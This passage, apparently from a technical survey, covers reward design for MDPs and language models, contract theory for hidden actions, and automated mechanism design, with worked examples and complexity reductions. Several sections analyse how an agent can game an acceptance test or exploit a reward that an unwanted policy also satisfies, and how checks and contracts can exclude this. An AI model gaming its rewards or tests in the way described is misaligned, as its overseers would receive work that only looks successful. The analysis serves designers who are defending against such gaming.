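| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

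In the cliff grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and every other step gives a reward of −1. The designer forbids moves to the edge of the cliff. The local search keeps its starting policy, which takes a detour to the goal. QGREEDY's policy only moves back and forth between the start and the state below it.

The action-hacking grid has three goals, worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the goal worth 50. The local search sends the agent to the goal worth 5. The designer then mainly has to make up for the difference between 5 and 10, because the agent can reach the goal worth 50 from its starting position only 20% of the time.

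In the third grid, the agent likes walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The best-performing admissible policy walks around the grass to the agent's usual goal. The local search finds a policy that goes to a different goal, which earns less but is easier to enforce.

These comparisons show that the choice of target can matter a great deal even in a tiny environment. Banihashem and colleagues compare the local search only with other heuristics, so the results don't measure how close it comes to the optimum.

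Integer programming can find an exact optimum. It can use a 0-or-1 variable to record whether the agent takes a given action, and linear constraints for everything else. Zhang and Parkes used this approach for the budget problem, though the running time can grow exponentially.

Gradient methods improve the incentives in small steps, but a small step often does not change the agent's behaviour. If an agent needs a bonus of 1 to switch actions, a bonus of 0.99 has no effect. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe how Yu and Ho avoided such jumps in behaviour by assuming that the agent is boundedly rational, which makes the problem continuous.

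Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the assumption that agents are perfectly rational and study a leader who pays several of them, each with its own MDP. Their algorithm adjusts the payments and the policies together, under the constraint that each agent's policy is optimal under those payments. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, where no small adjustment gives a first-order improvement, though a much better solution may exist elsewhere. They test it on a gridworld. The method assumes that agents break ties in the leader's favour, so it may leave an unwanted policy exactly as attractive as the intended one.

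### Choosing what to reward

Before setting any numbers, a designer has to decide what the reward should measure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) shows that one version of this choice is easy. The designer lists measurable outcomes, such as trip time or trip cost, along with the cost of including each one and the causal links between them. The reward must "cover" some of these outcomes. It covers an outcome if it includes the outcome itself or covers all of its direct causes. An outcome with no listed causes is covered only if the reward includes it directly.

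For example, suppose that the reward must cover trip time and battery use, and that distance and speed together determine both. Including distance costs 1, speed 2, trip time 4 and battery use 3. Including trip time and battery use directly costs 7, but including distance and speed covers both and costs 3.

Shi and Knox prove that a selection is a valid cover exactly when it contains at least one outcome on every causal path from an outcome without causes to a required one. Finding the lowest-cost cover therefore means finding the lowest-cost way to cut all these paths. This is the minimum-cut problem, which computers solve by calculating how much flow a network can carry. Each outcome becomes a pipe whose capacity is its cost, and each causal link becomes a pipe with unlimited capacity. The maximum flow equals the cost of the lowest-cost cut. With 50 outcomes and about 200 links, a standard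 algorithm needs at most a few million steps, up to a constant factor.

This looks like exact cover, but it differs because the definition lets a reward cover an outcome by covering *all* of its direct causes. If covering *any one* cause were enough, the problem would be NP-hard, because the designer could encode exact cover in it. The sets would be causes with a cost of 1 each, and the elements would be required outcomes that are too expensive to measure directly. A cover of cost k would then exist exactly when k sets contain all 3k elements.

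Linear programming shows the same difference. A linear program for minimum cut can include half of an outcome, but some optimal solution always uses only whole outcomes, so the program gives the right answer. For set covering, a linear program may give a total that is too low. Suppose the elements 1 to 4 must be covered using the sets {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. A linear program can take a third of each set, for a total of 4/3, but a cover made of whole sets needs two.

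The problem is therefore easy if the designer chooses to require measurements of everything that determines an outcome, but hard if any one good proxy is enough. Shi and Knox also assume that the designer knows the causal links. If the designer misses a cause, an outcome could be left uncovered without anyone noticing.

To set the weights in a linear reward, Shi and Knox ask a person to compare pairs of hypothetical trips. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and they choose questions to narrow the remaining possibilities as quickly as possible. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms. The resulting weights agree with all the answers, but the method doesn't check which policies an agent would prefer under them. They report no experiments.

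### Large learned agents

Language models fit some of these assumptions well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training on human judgements, describes a common view that treats a model's whole response to a prompt as a single action with a single reward. If the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, the threshold formula applies. However, the formula requires the reward of every possible response, and there are too many responses to list.

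The other common view treats each token, a word or part of a word, as an action. In *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), the state is all the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. The transitions are deterministic and each text can be reached in only one way, so the environment for each prompt is a tree. It meets the main assumptions of both STAR and DFAR, but their running times grow with the number of states. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives this number as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the context length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, that is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states. Banihashem and colleagues' local search has the same limitation because it requires storing a separate reward for each state and action.

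A neural network can compute the rewards without the huge table. But it uses the same weights for every response, so a change meant to correct one response also alters the rewards of others. The designer again has to find changes that work well together, which the tree had made unnecessary.

Models that use tools or talk to people over several turns also lose the simple structure, because a website or a user may reply in many ways. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) treats such an agent as seeing only part of its environment and having a limited budget for actions. Every action reduces the remaining budget, so it affects later states even if it changes nothing else.

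A designer can still try out reward functions and look at the results. *RDA* (2026) formalises this as a search for the reward function that leads the learning algorithm to the policy that best matches an instruction. The search needs no assumptions about the environment, and it takes into account what the agent actually learns. But the score depends only on the policy that training produced, so a reward function can score well even if an unwanted policy would earn just as much reward.

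## Contracts for agents whose actions are hidden

The designers in the previous sections could attach a reward to each action. Employers and clients often can't, because they see the results of the work but not the work itself. Contract theory studies what they can achieve by paying for results.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the basic model. The agent chooses one of n actions. Action i costs the agent c_i and leads to outcome j with probability q_ij. The principal sees only the outcome, and announces in advance a payment t_j for each one. Payments can't be negative, both sides care only about their average payoffs, and at least one action costs nothing, so the agent can always decline to make an effort. The contract also has to cover every outcome. Incomplete contracts, which some researchers use as a model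 of AI alignment, drop this assumption.

### The cheapest payment for one action

Suppose the principal wants the agent to take action i. The cheapest contract that achieves this solves a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } & \sum_j q_{ij}t_j\\
\text{subject to } & \sum_j q_{ij}t_j-c_i\;\ge\;\sum_j q_{kj}t_j-c_k && \text{for every other action } k\\
& t_j\ge 0 && \text{for every outcome } j
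\end{aligned}$$

A linear program finds the lowest expected payment that gets the agent to take a given action. Its constraints make the contract incentive compatible, meaning that no other action leaves the agent better off. With n actions and m outcomes, the program has m unknown payments and n − 1 comparisons between the given action and the others, so computers solve it quickly.

To find the most profitable contract, the principal solves the program once per action and keeps the action with the largest difference between expected reward and expected payment. This method goes back to Grossman and Hart (1983). Trying every target is practical here, unlike in the town with 30 junctions, because there are only n actions on the list. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that it is still unknown whether a *strongly* polynomial algorithm exists, meaning one whose number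 of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the costs and probabilities have.

Suppose an agent can shirk or work. Shirking costs the agent 0 and succeeds with probability 0.2, while working costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.7. If the principal pays t on success and nothing on failure, the agent is willing to work when 0.7t − 1 ≥ 0.2t, so t must be at least 2. At t = 2, the agent is indifferent between working and shirking, and the expected payment for working is 1.4, which is 0.4 more than the work costs the agent. Raising t to 2.2 makes working better than shirking by 0.1.

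### An action that no payment can exclude

We now add a third action, gaming, which costs 0.9 and succeeds with probability 0.75. For instance, the agent might tune a product to pass its acceptance test. Gaming costs less than working and succeeds more often, so a larger payment on success only makes gaming more attractive.

Paying for failure doesn't help either. The agent will choose working over gaming only if the contract pays at least 2 more for failure than for success, but will choose working over shirking only if it pays at least 2 more for success than for failure, so no contract can rule out both gaming and shirking.

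The reason is that the agent can imitate working. An agent that games ten times out of eleven and shirks once succeeds with probability 0.7, as if it had worked, but at an average cost of 0.82 instead of 1. Every contract pays the same on average for this mixture as for working, so at least one of gaming and shirking must be better for the agent than working. Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991 that a contract can induce an action exactly when no mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. If the designer wants the agent to prefer the action by a margin of at least ε, any mixture with the same outcome probabilities must cost at least ε more on average than the action.

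The principal can remove the obstacle with a further observation, such as checking a month later whether a success has lasted. Suppose honest successes always last, but 80% of gamed ones fade. If the principal pays 2 for a lasting success and nothing otherwise, working and shirking are each worth 0.4 to the agent, as before, and gaming is worth 0.15 × 2 − 0.9 = −0.6. The expected payment is again 1.4, so excluding gaming adds only the cost of the check.

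The check doesn't have to be very good. If it exposes at least 13.4% of gamed successes, the price stays at 1.4. Below that, the price rises steeply:

| Gamed successes exposed | Pay for failure | Pay for lasting success | Pay for faded success | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 8% | 1.33 | 3.33 | 0 | 2.73 |
| 1% | 24.67 | 26.67 | 0 | 26.07 |

The principal can't fine the agent, so it can punish a faded success only by withholding money that it pays for every other outcome, including failure. The less often the check detects gaming, the larger this payment must be to deter it.

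### Profit and exclusion

Most results about contracts concern a principal who wants the highest profit, and such a principal may be willing to let the agent take a bad action. Suppose a success is worth 2.5 and the agent can only shirk or work. Paying 2 for success gets the agent to work and brings a profit of 0.7 × (2.5 − 2) = 0.35. Paying nothing lets the agent shirk and brings 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The most profitable contract therefore lets the agent shirk, even though working creates more value after costs (0.75 against 0.5).

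A designer can exclude unacceptable actions by adapting the linear program to pick one acceptable action as the target, require it to beat every unacceptable action by ε, and drop the comparisons with other acceptable actions. Solving one such program per acceptable action is enough to minimise, say, the sum of all promised payments. The expected payment is harder to minimise because it depends on which acceptable action the agent takes, and a nearly optimal agent might take the one worst for the principal.

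*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) solves a closely related problem. The agent may take any action that gives it a payoff within δ of its best, and the principal maximises its worst-case profit. The algorithm guesses the agent's best action a\* and the near-best action w that is worst for the principal. Every action must then be either worse than a\* for the agent by at least δ or at least as profitable as w for the principal.

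This is the "or" that caused trouble in reward design, and with 30 actions it could again mean 2³⁰ combinations. But in a contract, both conditions limit the same quantity, the expected payment for a. Write R_a for the expected reward from action a, U for the agent's utility from a\* and V for the principal's profit from w. The conditions are

$$\text{payment for } a\le c_a+U-\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{payment for } a\le R_a-V$$

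Only the higher limit matters, and the second is higher exactly when R_a − c_a is at least U + V − δ. Because this threshold is the same for every action, the principal can sort the actions by R_a − c_a and try each place in the list where the switch between limits could occur. This leaves n + 1 possibilities instead of 2ⁿ. With 30 actions, the algorithm solves 30 × 30 × 31 = 27,900 linear programs. To handle a list of forbidden actions, the designer removes the second option for each of them.

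If all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the principal's worst-case profit with this protection is at most 2√δ − δ below the best profit with a perfectly optimal agent. For δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.19. To prove this, Bacchiocchi and colleagues move the payment for each outcome a fraction √δ of the way towards the principal's reward for that outcome, which makes actions that are bad for the principal less attractive to the agent.

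### Too many outcomes to list

The linear program is fast to solve only when there are few enough outcomes to list. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) consider a sales agent who may sell any subset of m products. Under each action, each product sells independently with a known probability. The problem has a short description, but there are 2ᵐ possible outcomes, so with 30 products the program has more than a billion unknowns.

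Some optimal contract pays for at most n − 1 of these outcomes, but finding them is hard. The principal wants to pay for outcomes that the target action produces much more often than the other actions do, and finding the outcome that best distinguishes the target action is NP-hard even with three actions. If the number of actions can grow as well, then for every constant c it is NP-hard to find a contract that earns at least 1/c of the highest possible profit.

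The proof starts with a single product worth 10 to the principal if it sells. The product always sells if the agent makes an effort, which costs the agent 8.1, and sells one time in ten otherwise. The smallest payment per sale that induces effort is 9, because the agent then expects to earn 0.9 either way (9 − 8.1 = 0.1 × 9). This leaves the principal a profit of 1, the same as the expected profit from paying nothing. A principal who could see the effort would pay 8.1 and earn 1.9.

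The other products are worthless, but their sales may reveal whether the agent made an effort. They encode a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each:

1. Each variable gets one worthless product. "Sold" means true and "unsold" means false.
2. Effort sells each worthless product with probability one half, so it produces every pattern of sales equally often.
3. The agent has one way of shirking for each clause. It never sells the products of variables that the clause wants true, always sells those that it wants false, and sells the rest with probability one half. It can therefore only produce patterns that violate its clause.

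If some pattern satisfies every clause, no way of shirking can produce it. The principal pays only when that pattern occurs and the valuable product sells, and earns 1.9. If every pattern violates close to an eighth of the clauses, shirking in a randomly chosen way produces each pattern almost as often as effort does. The worthless products are then almost no evidence of effort, and the profit stays close to 1. Håstad proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. Adding more levels of effort can widen the gap between the two profits from a factor of nearly 2 to any constant factor.

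With 30 variables, the better contract would pay about 8.7 billion with a probability of about one in a billion. Only an agent indifferent to risk would accept this, and a cap on payments would rule it out. A payment slightly above 9 for the valuable product excludes every way of shirking in both cases, so the difficulty also concerns the price of inducing effort. But Dütting and colleagues extend the hardness result to finding the lowest payment that induces one chosen action, which is what a designer needs when only one action is acceptable.

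A relaxed requirement, δ-incentive compatibility, allows the recommended action to leave the agent at most δ worse off than its best alternative. When the number of actions is fixed, an algorithm can find, in time polynomial in m and 1/δ, a contract that meets this requirement and earns the principal at least as much as the best exactly incentive-compatible contract. When the number of actions is not fixed, finding a δ-incentive compatible contract that guarantees more than 65% of that profit is NP-hard if expected rewards are at most 1 and δ is at most 1/400. For any fixed δ, however, a contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the reward secures a constant fraction of the most value the principal and agent could create together.

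Approximate incentive compatibility is little use for excluding bad actions, because it assumes that the agent will take the principal's preferred action whenever that action is within δ of the agent's best payoff. In the gaming example, a payment of 1.64 on success makes shirking and gaming each worth about 0.33 to the agent and working worth 0.15. With δ = 0.19, this contract counts as inducing work, because the agent loses only about 0.18 by working. Dütting and colleagues show how to turn a δ-incentive-compatible contract into an exact one with only a small loss of profit, but the agent may then take a different action, and no such conversion could make the agent in this example work.

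### An agent that combines actions

A project often consists of several tasks, and the agent may do any subset of them. Suppose the project either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the principal, or fails. A contract is then a single number α, the share of the reward that the agent receives on success. The principal's problem is still difficult, because n tasks give the agent 2ⁿ subsets to choose from, and its choice may change at many values of α.

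The best contract is easy to compute when the tasks are gross substitutes. This means that if some tasks become more costly, the agent still has a best subset that contains every task it had chosen before whose cost has not changed. Two ways of advertising the same product can meet this condition, but a left shoe and a right shoe don't, because a buyer who gives up the left shoe when its price rises has no use for the right one. Under gross substitutes, the agent's best subset is easy to compute and changes at only polynomially many values of α, the agent's share of the reward, so the principal can try them all. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) identifies a wider class of projects, with both substitutes and complements, in which the number of changes grows at most in proportion to n², where n is the number of tasks.

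A success function is submodular if each task adds less the more tasks the agent is already doing. Submodular functions include all gross-substitutes functions and some others. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2023) proves that for submodular functions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best profit unless P equals NP.

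Like the exact-cover proof for reward design, this proof starts from a covering problem. It is NP-hard to tell whether some k sets from a collection cover all the elements or whether any 2k sets leave a substantial part uncovered. The proof turns each set into a task for the agent. Done alone, each of these tasks raises the probability of success by 1/(2k) and costs the agent 99.99% of that amount. One extra task raises the probability by one half and costs 99.9999% of that amount.

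If k sets cover everything without overlapping, a share of 99.99% is enough to get the agent to do all k tasks, and the principal keeps at least 0.00005. If no such cover exists, the tasks overlap too much for the agent to do many of them at that share. The principal then does best by raising the share to at least 99.9999%, which gets the agent to do the extra task but leaves a profit of at most 0.000001. An algorithm that always found a contract earning more than a fiftieth of the best profit could therefore distinguish the two cases, and other percentages give the same result for any constant fraction. The profits in the two cases differ by a factor of at least 50, but the principal loses less than 0.00005 on a project worth 1.

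Most of this difficulty lies in predicting the agent. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) show in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* that the problem can be intractable for a team of only two, whereas an approximation scheme exists for a single agent if the principal can look up the agent's best subset of actions for any prices. When the cost of a subset needn't be the sum of its parts, finding the exact optimum can take exponentially many of these queries, so *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026) studies how close a principal can get with few. The hardness theorem for submodular functions also assumes that the agent always finds its best subset, which is itself NP-hard.

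Some agents try actions one at a time and stop when they are satisfied. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) gives the example of a recruiter who interviews candidates and presents the best one. The agent bears the cost of each attempt, and the principal pays only for the final outcome.

If the attempts are independent, the agent's best strategy is to make them in descending order of reservation value and stop when it already has a payment at least as large as the next attempt's reservation value. An attempt's reservation value is the guaranteed payment at which the agent would no longer make it. For example, an interview that costs 1 and has an even chance of earning 6 has a reservation value of 4, because ½ × (6 − 4) = 1. If the principal pays a fixed share of the reward, the order changes only a polynomial number of times as the share rises, so the best share is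 easy to find. The best general contract is also easy to find if the number of possible outcomes is fixed, but whether it is easy to find otherwise is an open question.

The covering problem arises again when attempts are correlated. Each possible state of the world is an element, and each attempt covers the states in which it would succeed. The project succeeds if at least one attempt covers the true state. Ezra and colleagues use this to prove that approximating the best contract within any constant factor is NP-hard, even if the only outcomes are success and failure.

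### An agent of unknown type

The principal may not know the agent's costs or abilities. *Bayesian Agency* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) assumes that the agent is one of ℓ types with known probabilities and that the principal must offer every type the same contract. It proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/ℓ of the best profit. Specifically, none can guarantee a fraction proportional to 1/ℓ^(1−p), for any constant p > 0.

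The proof uses a problem from the first section, finding a large group of mutual strangers in a network. Each member of the network becomes a type of agent with one profitable action. To induce that action, the principal must promise a large payment for an outcome tied to that type. But this payment also tempts the member's friends to take a less profitable action, so the principal can earn a good profit only from types that are mutual strangers. All the profits in this construction are tiny. With 30 types, they total less than 0.00000002 when the best outcome is worth 1.

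Computing the best contract is easy if either the number of types or the number of outcomes is fixed. Randomness can also help, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's work. According to *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026), a principal can efficiently compute a menu of lotteries over contracts that comes close to the highest possible profit, although the best menu without lotteries is hard to compute. The paper also reports that describing each type by a single number, such as its cost per hour, doesn't by itself make the problem easy.

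Excluding bad actions for every type is a separate problem. If each type has only one acceptable action, all the requirements are linear, and one linear program finds a suitable contract or shows that none exists. If a type may have several acceptable actions, deciding whether a suitable contract exists is NP-hard, even with an unlimited budget. The proof is a short reduction from 3-SAT that uses a margin of 0.1, a "true" outcome and a "false" outcome for each variable, and one neutral outcome.

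- Each clause becomes a type with three acceptable actions. Each costs 0.9 and leads to the outcome that would satisfy the clause through one of its variables. The type's unacceptable action is free and leads to the neutral outcome. At least one of the three outcomes must therefore pay at least 1 more than the neutral one.
- Each variable becomes a type whose acceptable action is free and leads to the neutral outcome. Its unacceptable action costs 0.85 and leads to the variable's "true" or "false" outcome with equal probability. The amounts by which these two outcomes pay more than the neutral one can then add up to at most 1.5, so they can't both reach 1.

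A suitable contract therefore selects at most one value for each variable and satisfies every clause. Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, the designer can pay 1 for the outcomes that match it and nothing for the others. A large enough penalty always worked for forbidden actions in an MDP, but it can fail here because the designer can't penalise an action directly and a payment meant for one type also reaches the others.

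### Keeping the agent guessing

A principal can also offer a deliberately ambiguous contract, announcing several payment rules without saying which one will apply. The agent is assumed to judge each action by the rule with the lowest expected payment for that action.

This can exclude gaming without any extra check. Suppose rule A pays 2 for success and nothing for failure, and rule B pays 0.8 for success and 2.8 for failure. The agent's utilities are as follows:

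| Action | Under rule A | Under rule B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Gaming | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Working | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At an expected payment of 1.4, working is now as good for the agent as shirking or gaming, and slightly larger payments make it strictly better. Rule A deters shirking and rule B deters gaming, so neither rule needs to deter both.

*Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) shows that this division of labour is general. For a target action and k rules, one can build an optimal contract by splitting the other actions into k groups, using the linear program to find the cheapest rule that deters each group, and adding a flat payment to the cheaper rules so that all k cost as much as the most expensive one.

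The problem is easy when one rule covers every rival action or when there are n − 1 rules, one for each rival action. In between, the principal has to choose how to group the actions, which resembles assigning jobs to k machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. Dütting and colleagues use that scheduling problem to prove that finding the best contract is NP-hard for intermediate values of k. For some k close to n/3, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than three quarters of the best profit unless P equals NP. Having one rule too few can also halve the profit.

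Ambiguity rules out gaming only if the agent is as pessimistic as the agent in the model. An agent that considers rules A and B equally likely expects 1.4 whether it succeeds or fails, so it shirks. An agent that randomises can still imitate working by gaming ten times out of eleven, and it then earns 0.58 under either rule instead of 0.4.

### Paying a fixed share

Many of these difficulties disappear if the principal uses a linear contract, which pays a fixed share α of the reward. With a listed set of actions, the best share is easy to find, but the resulting contract can earn as little as 1/n of the best contract's profit. The loss is large only if there are many actions and both their rewards and their costs are widely spread. In a typical three-action example from Dütting and colleagues' introduction, the best linear contract earns 3 and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5.

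When the agent's type is unknown, linear contracts can earn less than the optimum by a factor proportional to the number of types, but Castiglioni and colleagues' hardness result shows that no fast method can do much better in the worst case. Their proof also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of types. If rewards are at most 1 and the best possible profit is P, the best of the three linear contracts that give the agent ½, ¾ or ⅞ of the reward earns at least (P − ⅛)/6. For P = 0.5 this is 0.0625, an eighth of the optimum.

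Linear contracts are also much easier to learn by trial and error. The introduction reports results by Zhu and colleagues on a principal who knows neither the agent's costs nor its probabilities. For general contracts with m outcomes, the average loss after S rounds can't shrink faster than S^(−1/(m+2)). With ten outcomes and ignoring constant factors, reducing the average loss to 0.1 takes about 10¹² rounds. For linear contracts, the loss shrinks like S^(−1/3), so the same reduction takes about 1,000 rounds, but this loss is measured only against the best linear contract.

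Their best-known advantage concerns actions that the principal has never thought of. Suppose the principal knows one action with expected reward R₀ and cost c₀. The agent can get αR₀ − c₀ from it, so it will choose an unknown action only if that action is at least as good. Costs can't be negative, so the unknown action's expected reward must be at least R₀ − c₀/α. The principal's profit is therefore at least

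$$(1-\alpha)\left(R_0-\frac{c_0}{\alpha}\right)$$

Carroll proved in 2015 that no other kind of contract gives a better worst-case guarantee in this situation. If success is worth 10 and the principal knows the agent can work, then R₀ = 7 and c₀ = 1. A 20% share, equal to the payment of 2 in the first example, guarantees a profit of 1.6, and a 38% share guarantees about 2.7.

The guarantee doesn't exclude any action. With a share of 38%, the agent in the example will game, and the principal's recorded profit will be 0.75 × 6.2 = 4.65. That is a good result if a gamed success is worth 10. If it only looks like a success, the principal pays 3.8 for something worthless, which still counts as 10 in the guarantee.

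## Mechanisms for agents whose preferences are hidden

Agents can hide their preferences as well as their actions. A designer who needs to know those preferences has to ask, so the behaviour to rule out is lying. Mechanism design studies rules that turn agents' reports into a decision. In automated mechanism design, a computer works out these rules from the possible outcomes, the preferences each agent might have, the probabilities of those preferences, and an objective such as the agents' total welfare.

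*Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's 2006 dissertation, gives the example of a divorcing couple who own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to either of them, keep it in joint ownership in a museum, or burn it. Each spouse is mildly attached to the painting with probability 0.8 and strongly attached with probability 0.2:

| | Gets the painting | Joint ownership | The other gets it | Painting burned |
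|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly attached | 2 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Strongly attached | 100 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

Each row is a *type*, meaning one set of preferences that an agent might have. The arbitrator knows the table and the probabilities, but only the spouses know their own types. If the arbitrator could see the types and always gave the painting to whoever cared more, expected welfare would be 37.3. But if the arbitrator simply asks, both spouses have a reason to claim a strong attachment.

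### What counts as truthful

Under the two common definitions, a rule works in *dominant strategies* if telling the truth is best for each agent whatever the others report. It works in *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if telling the truth is best on average when the others also tell the truth.

The choice makes a large difference to the couple. Without payments or lotteries, the best rule in dominant strategies is to ignore the reports and always give the painting to the same person, for an expected welfare of 21.6. In Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the arbitrator can do better with a threat. If both spouses report a mild attachment, they keep joint ownership. If only one reports a strong attachment, that spouse gets the painting. If both report a strong attachment, the arbitrator burns it. A mildly attached husband then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if he tells the truth and 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 ×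 10 = −0.4 if he lies. Expected welfare is 32.5, even though the arbitrator burns the painting one time in 25.

By the *revelation principle*, the designer can consider only rules that make truthful reports optimal, because rules that anticipate lies can't do better. If a rule leads to good outcomes when agents lie to it in their own interest, the designer can put an interface in front of it that takes each agent's report and passes on the lie that an agent with those preferences would have told. Nobody gains by lying to the interface, and the outcomes are the same as before.

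### Why deterministic rules are hard to find

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this search is still hard when the designer can use neither payments nor chance. Deciding whether any truthful rule reaches a given level of expected welfare is NP-complete with only two agents, under either definition of truthfulness.

For dominant strategies, they start from the problem of finding a group of mutual strangers in a network. Each agent's type is a random member of the network, and the main outcomes are as follows:

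- If both agents report the same member, the rule can choose a generous outcome, worth 2 to each agent, or a modest one, worth 1 to each.
- If they report two strangers, both get 2.
- If they report two friends, the rule has to favour one agent, who gets a very large amount, while the other gets 1.

An agent who would get 1 can instead copy the other agent's report, and will get 2 if the rule is generous for the member reported. So if the rule is generous for two members who are friends, one of the agents will lie whenever those two members are the true types. A truthful rule can therefore be generous only for members who are all strangers to each other, and each member it is generous for adds a little to expected welfare.

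With 30 members and 100 friendships, each extra stranger adds only about 0.002 to an expected welfare of about 1,003. This proof therefore shows that reaching an exact target is hard, but not that getting close is hard. A stronger result holds for auctions in which one bidder's information affects another's value for the item. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) proves that, with four bidders and for any chosen factor, it is NP-hard to tell whether some deterministic mechanism achieves the ideal ratio of 1 or all of them miss it by more than that factor. The problem is easy with two bidders and open with three.

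For Bayes-Nash equilibrium, Conitzer and Sandholm start from the knapsack problem. The courier example illustrates the translation, with three districts of weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 9, 7 and 7, and a weight limit of 10. The first agent has one type for each district, with probabilities 6/16, 5/16 and 5/16. The second agent is either ordinary or special. When it is ordinary, the rule can either "pack" the first agent's district, which adds the district's value to the welfare total, or choose an outcome worth 16 to the second agent. An ordinary second agent therefore expects 16 minus the packed weight if it tells the truth, and gets 16 − 10 = 6 for certain if it pretends to be special. This means it has no reason to lie as long as the packed weight is within the limit of 10. Packing the two districts of weight 5 leaves it with 6, the same as it would get by lying. Packing the harbour and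 one other district leaves it with 5, so it lies.

The problem is hard even when agents aren't trying to outguess each other. *Automated Mechanism Design* proves that it stays NP-complete when only one agent reports anything and everyone knows the other agent's preferences.

### How lotteries make the problem easy

The problem becomes a linear program if the rule may choose outcomes by lottery. Let p(o | θ₁, θ₂) be the probability of outcome o when the agents report types θ₁ and θ₂, and let u₁(θ₁, o) be the value of that outcome to the first agent. Truth is a dominant strategy for this agent if, for every θ₁, every lie θ̂₁ and every θ₂,

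$$\sum_o p(o\mid\theta_1,\theta_2)\,u_1(\theta_1,o)\;\ge\;\sum_o p(o\mid\hat\theta_1,\theta_2)\,u_1(\theta_1,o)$$

For Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the designer averages both sides of each incentive constraint over θ₂. The utilities are known numbers, so the constraints and expected welfare are linear in the unknown probabilities. A deterministic rule needs every probability to be 0 or 1, which linear constraints can't express.

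A small example from Conitzer and Sandholm shows what a lottery can do. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing an outing. Ben's preferences are known, while Ann is equally likely to be a casual or a keen concertgoer:

| | Concert | Cinema | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Ann | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Keen Ann | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The ideal rule picks the museum if Ann is casual and the concert if she is keen, for an average total of (4 + 8)/2 = 6. But a casual Ann would then claim to be keen, because the concert is worth 1 to her and the museum nothing. The best deterministic rule deters this lie by sending a casual Ann to the cinema, which lowers the average to 5. A lottery with equal chances of cinema and museum is worth 1 to a casual Ann, just enough to deter the lie, and gives an average of 5.5. If the designer wants telling the truth to be better for a casual Ann by 0.1, raising the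 chance of the cinema to 55% is enough, and lowers the average by only another 0.05.

In the painting example, the arbitrator can threaten only about a 45% chance of burning the painting if both spouses claim a strong attachment. Combining this threat with a lottery when both claim a mild attachment raises expected welfare from 32.5 to 35.1.

Lotteries can also exclude outcomes that no deterministic rule can. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which an agent of either type values three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3. One type must get the middle outcome and the other must never get it. A deterministic rule would have to give both types the same outcome, since otherwise one of them would lie. Giving the second type an even lottery between the best and worst outcomes solves the problem, because the lottery's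 average value is also 2. However, both types are then indifferent between the two treatments, and because they have the same preferences, no rule can make each of them strictly prefer its own.

Lotteries are not always acceptable. Zhang and colleagues find it hard to imagine a university openly admitting students at random. The linear program also needs a probability for every outcome under every combination of reports, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With four types per agent and four outcomes, the program needs 1,024 probabilities for four agents and about 4.4 trillion for 20. In the dissertation's tests with dominant strategies, going from four agents to five raised the average solving time from 1.3 to 48 seconds with lotteries, and from 8 to 710 seconds without them.

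A long list of *outcomes* is easier to handle if it has structure. Suppose the agents must settle 30 yes-or-no issues, and their utilities add up across issues. There are more than a billion outcomes, but only the chance of a "yes" or "no" on each issue affects expected utility, so the program needs just 60 probabilities per combination of reports. *Automated Mechanism Design* shows that optimal lotteries are then easy to compute for a fixed number of agents. If the mechanism must be deterministic, the problem is NP-complete even with one reporting agent that has only two types.

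### What payments change

Payments can make it easy to maximise welfare without lotteries. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. An agent that exaggerates to change the outcome pays for the harm to the others, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. VCG is easy to compute, but it maximises welfare only if the designer doesn't count the payments as a loss.

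If payments do count as a loss, the arbitrator can give the painting to the wife for a payment of 2 if she reports a strong attachment, and to the husband otherwise. The painting then always goes to someone who values it most. Expected welfare after subtracting the payment is 36.9, which is more than the lottery achieves.

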